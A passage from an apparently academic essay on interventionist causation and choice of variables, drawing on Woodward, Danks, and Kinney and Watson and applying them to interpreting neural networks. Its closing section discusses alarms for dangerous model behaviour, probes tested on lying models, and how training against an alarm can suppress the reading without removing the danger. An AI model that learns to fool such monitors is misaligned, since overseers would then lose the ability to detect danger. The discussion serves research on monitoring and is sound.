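The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock similarly call the choice of variables partly subjective but regard the structural equations for the chosen variables as objective. In the grill example, we can choose to leave out the gas level, but we can't choose whether turning the knob changes the flame. This division works only if the chosen variables have determinate effects, and a poor choice of variables can leave no objective equation to find. In version 1 of the cholesterol example, no single probability describes the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium.

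### Causes relative to a set of variables

Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that this makes causation depend on how we represent the world. Woodward replied that X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if X counts as a cause of Y relative to at least one set of variables, whether or not anyone knows of that set. Under this definition, only direct causation is still relative to a particular set of variables.

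The two definitions disagree when effects cancel. Suppose exercise, P, heats the body directly but also causes sweating, R, which cools it. With Q for the change in body temperature, let

$$R = 2P, \qquad Q = 2P - R$$

Raising exercise (P) by 1 adds 2 to body temperature (Q) directly and removes 2 through sweating, so the temperature stays the same. In a model with only exercise and temperature, no intervention on exercise changes the temperature, so exercise isn't a cause by the original definition. If we add sweating to the model and hold it fixed, each unit of exercise raises the temperature by 2. Exercise is therefore a cause of body temperature by the later definition, even for someone who doesn't know about sweating.

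Defenders of the original definition reply that the point of interventionism is to connect causal claims with ways of changing things. Under the later definition, someone who believes that exercise affects body temperature but doesn't know about sweating has a true belief, but doesn't know how to use it. Defenders also argue that an intervention must come from outside the system. Since nothing is outside the universe, it is unclear what the causal structure of the whole universe would be. In their view, a causal question has an objective answer, but only once we have drawn a boundary around a system.

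Both sides expect the same result from every experiment on exercise, sweating and temperature. They disagree about whether to call exercise a cause when the model leaves out sweating. This relativity doesn't let an investigator choose the facts, because "relative to exercise and temperature alone, exercise is not a cause" is true whatever she wants. The later definition is also useful in practice, as a reminder that an experiment may show no effect because two effects cancel.

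### Whether two goals can conflict

Danks (2015) argues in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology* that two theories of the same subject can each be best for some scientific goal and yet posit incompatible things. When researchers construct variables from raw measurements to predict a target, the best variables for predicting it from observation may differ from the best ones for predicting it after an intervention. Danks gives two cases, one based on artificial causal systems and the other on how climate scientists divide the ocean into regions.

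If a single score combined all the goals, one set of variables would again be best. Danks knows of no concrete proposal for such a score and sees no clear grounds for weighting the goals in any particular way. He thinks there are several right sets because we can't observe the world's objects directly, so the plurality doesn't depend on scientists having different values or limited minds.

The images of bars are a small example of his contrast. A researcher who only observes the images reports that a vertical bar goes with a higher probability of the behaviour, while one who adds vertical bars reports that they make no difference. Both are right, and they would contradict each other only if each claimed that her classes were the only real kinds of image.

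Danks's argument is a good reason to reject that extra claim, but it doesn't show that two goals can produce contradictory claims about the same intervention. Two sets of variables can also be incompatible in the weaker sense that they can't appear together in one causal model. Total cholesterol and its components are incompatible in this sense, but a model containing the total and a separate model containing the components can both be accurate.

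*Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal* (Ludwig, 2015) argues for a stronger form of relativity, in which the truth of statements about race, intelligence or obesity depends on the choice of categories, and this choice often depends on values other than the pursuit of truth. A muscular athlete, for example, may be obese by body mass index but not by percentage of body fat. A health service might choose between these definitions by considering which would lead to more harmful mistakes. Once it states its definition, its values no longer affect whether the athlete meets it, but people who hear only the word "obese" may assume a different definition.

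Dong would replace the question "Is X a cause?" with "Should we use X as a cause in this type of study?" The answer depends on the study's aim and context, and on the advantages and disadvantages of using X. He doubts that anyone will find a rigorous definition of well-defined interventions or an easy method for choosing variables.

His two conditions for a well-defined intervention depend on the investigator in different ways. She chooses which effect to study, but whether X has a determinate influence on it depends on the system. Whether she can identify that influence also depends on her data and resources. So a variable could become unsuitable for her study because she lost access to a laboratory, even though its effects would be the same.

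### Why some coarse variables work

An investigator's purposes alone can't explain why pressure is a useful variable while most other functions of a gas's molecules are useless. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, look for an explanation in general features of the world that causal reasoning relies on. They compare this reliance to the assumption in human vision that light comes from above, which works because it is usually true.

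One such feature is that large-scale behaviour often doesn't depend on small-scale details. We can predict what a bulldozer will do without knowing the state of its quarks, and we couldn't study bulldozers otherwise. Another is that many quantities are almost independent of one another. Weinberger and colleagues explain this near-independence partly by physics. Gravity and electromagnetic forces weaken with distance, large objects are usually electrically neutral, and the earth's gravity overwhelms that of nearby objects.

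Whether variables are independent can also depend on the level of detail and the timescale. The exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may be correlated with where its owner sits, because of gravity, but positions recorded to ten decimal places are not. Rainfall is effectively independent of crop growth over five years, even if farming changes the climate in the long run. Once we have chosen a level of detail and a timescale, whether the resulting variables are independent is a fact about the world.

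The physical part of this explanation doesn't apply to a layer of a neural network. Any coordinate of a transformer's residual stream can affect any neuron in the next block, and its influence doesn't weaken with distance. Whether coarse variables work there depends on what training has produced. Activation plateaus suggest that later layers ignore many small differences between activations, but the effects of reconstruction error show that some differences outside the chosen variables matter.

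### Variables for an agent with preferences

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, build the investigator's purposes into causal feature learning. They criticize the standard method using an invented example about smoking and age at death. The method keeps two brands of cigarette apart because their effects differ very slightly. It also merges death before 50 with death after 90 because, for each choice about smoking, one is as likely as the other.

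Their version adds a utility function u(c, e), a number for how much an agent likes the combination of action c and outcome e. The expected utility of an action is

$$EU(c) = \sum_e P(e \mid do(c))\,u(c, e)$$

Two actions share a value if both have the highest expected utility available, or if neither does, so the action variable has at most two values, "best" and "not best". Two outcomes share a value if the agent likes them equally, whichever action led to them.

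The table gives the expected utilities that follow from Kinney and Watson's numbers for one agent. We add a second agent, who enjoys Marlboro cigarettes more and assigns 200 extra units of utility to every outcome of smoking them.

| Action | Death at 50–69 | Death at 70–89 | Expected utility, first agent | Expected utility, second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke Marlboro | 0.25 | 0.698 | 1,772 | 1,972 |
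| Smoke another brand | 0.25 | 0.702 | 1,729 | 1,729 |
| Don't smoke | 0.05 | 0.948 | 1,947 | 1,947 |

For the first agent, not smoking is best, so the two kinds of smoking share a value. For the second, smoking Marlboro is best, so smoking another brand shares a value with not smoking. The agents have different purposes, so they merge different states of the same system and use different variables. But they agree about every probability in the table, so their causal claims don't conflict.

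The second agent's variable is a poor cause of age at death. Setting it to "not best" is an ambiguous manipulation, because the chance of dying at 50–69 is then 25% if the person smokes another brand and 5% if she doesn't smoke. The first agent's variable looks like the ordinary distinction between smokers and non-smokers only because of the numbers in this example. The rule groups the brands without comparing their effects, and it would put a deadly poison in the same class as them. It is a good way to sort actions for someone who only wants to know which one to take.

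Kinney and Watson also prove a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem. Their algorithm merges observed states with the same expected utility, which reduces the number of experiments needed to find the best action. But states with the same expected utility can have different effects. If utility is measured in pounds, for example, a certain gain of £50 has the same expected utility as a coin toss for £100 or nothing.

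They then reanalysed the 13,140 weeks of data on Pacific winds and sea temperatures. Their imagined agent strongly prefers temperatures very close to 26°C. The standard method found four wind patterns. Their method was set to look for four clusters but found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the westerly winds associated with El Niño.

Kinney and Watson answer the objection that such an algorithm merely returns the agent's interests, and discovers nothing about the system, by saying that all scientific discovery is directed at goals. A more direct answer is that the algorithm has to learn from the data which winds go with 26°C, because the agent's liking for that temperature contains no information about them. Here the utility depends only on the temperature, so it mostly serves to choose the effect. Woodward can accept that choice without making causal truth relative, but he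 should resist treating two states as causally equivalent just because their expected utilities match.

### Predicting, editing and detecting danger

Three researchers studying one network could disagree about its variables in the same way. In the earlier example of reconstruction error, a latent f and the error e together determined a later quantity, y = 2f + 3e.

The first researcher, who wants to predict y in ordinary text, can use the fitted slope of 3.5 and leave e out of her model. The second, who wants to edit the network, needs the coefficient of 2 and a model that includes e, so that he can hold e fixed. Their numbers conflict only if both researchers call them "the effect of f". By Woodward's standard, only the coefficient of 2 is an effect. For Halpern and Hitchcock, the researchers may choose which variables to include, but the network's weights determine the coefficients 2 and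 3.

Danks's position implies that neither list of variables has to be the network's one true set of features. This fits Leask and colleagues' advice to try dictionaries of several sizes for each task. But Danks's position doesn't justify planning an edit with a variable that was chosen for prediction. Investigators have to ask Dong's question again for each use.

Whether a latent counts as a cause can depend on which other variables the causal model includes, and this matters most to someone editing the network. For example, removing a latent might not change the output because a later block compensates. In a causal model with only the latent and the output, the latent isn't a cause. If the model also includes the later block, the latent may count as one, and the editor learns that he must hold that block fixed for the removal to change the output. Someone who only predicts the output of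 unedited runs can ignore this dependence.

The third researcher wants an alarm for dangerous behaviour. Let p be the probability of danger given an activation, L the cost of missing a danger and F the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, she should raise the alarm when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + L}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the alarm should go off when the probability of danger is above 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. A developer using the first threshold would therefore label an activation with a 5% probability of danger "safe", while a developer using the second would label it "dangerous", although they agree about the probability. Like Kinney and Watson's variable, the alarm groups states by which action is best, so a developer who reports the alarm should also report the probability and how bad they judged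 each mistake to be.

A detector needs to read something whose relation to the danger still holds in the situations where people use it, even if what it reads isn't a cause of the danger. The probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on both prompted and trained lies show how that relation can fail to hold.

The requirements change again if developers use the alarm as a training signal and adjust the network until the alarm stops, because they are then intervening on the reading. If the reading is correlated with the danger but doesn't cause it, training may lower the reading without removing the danger, just as pushing up a barometer's needle doesn't prevent a storm.
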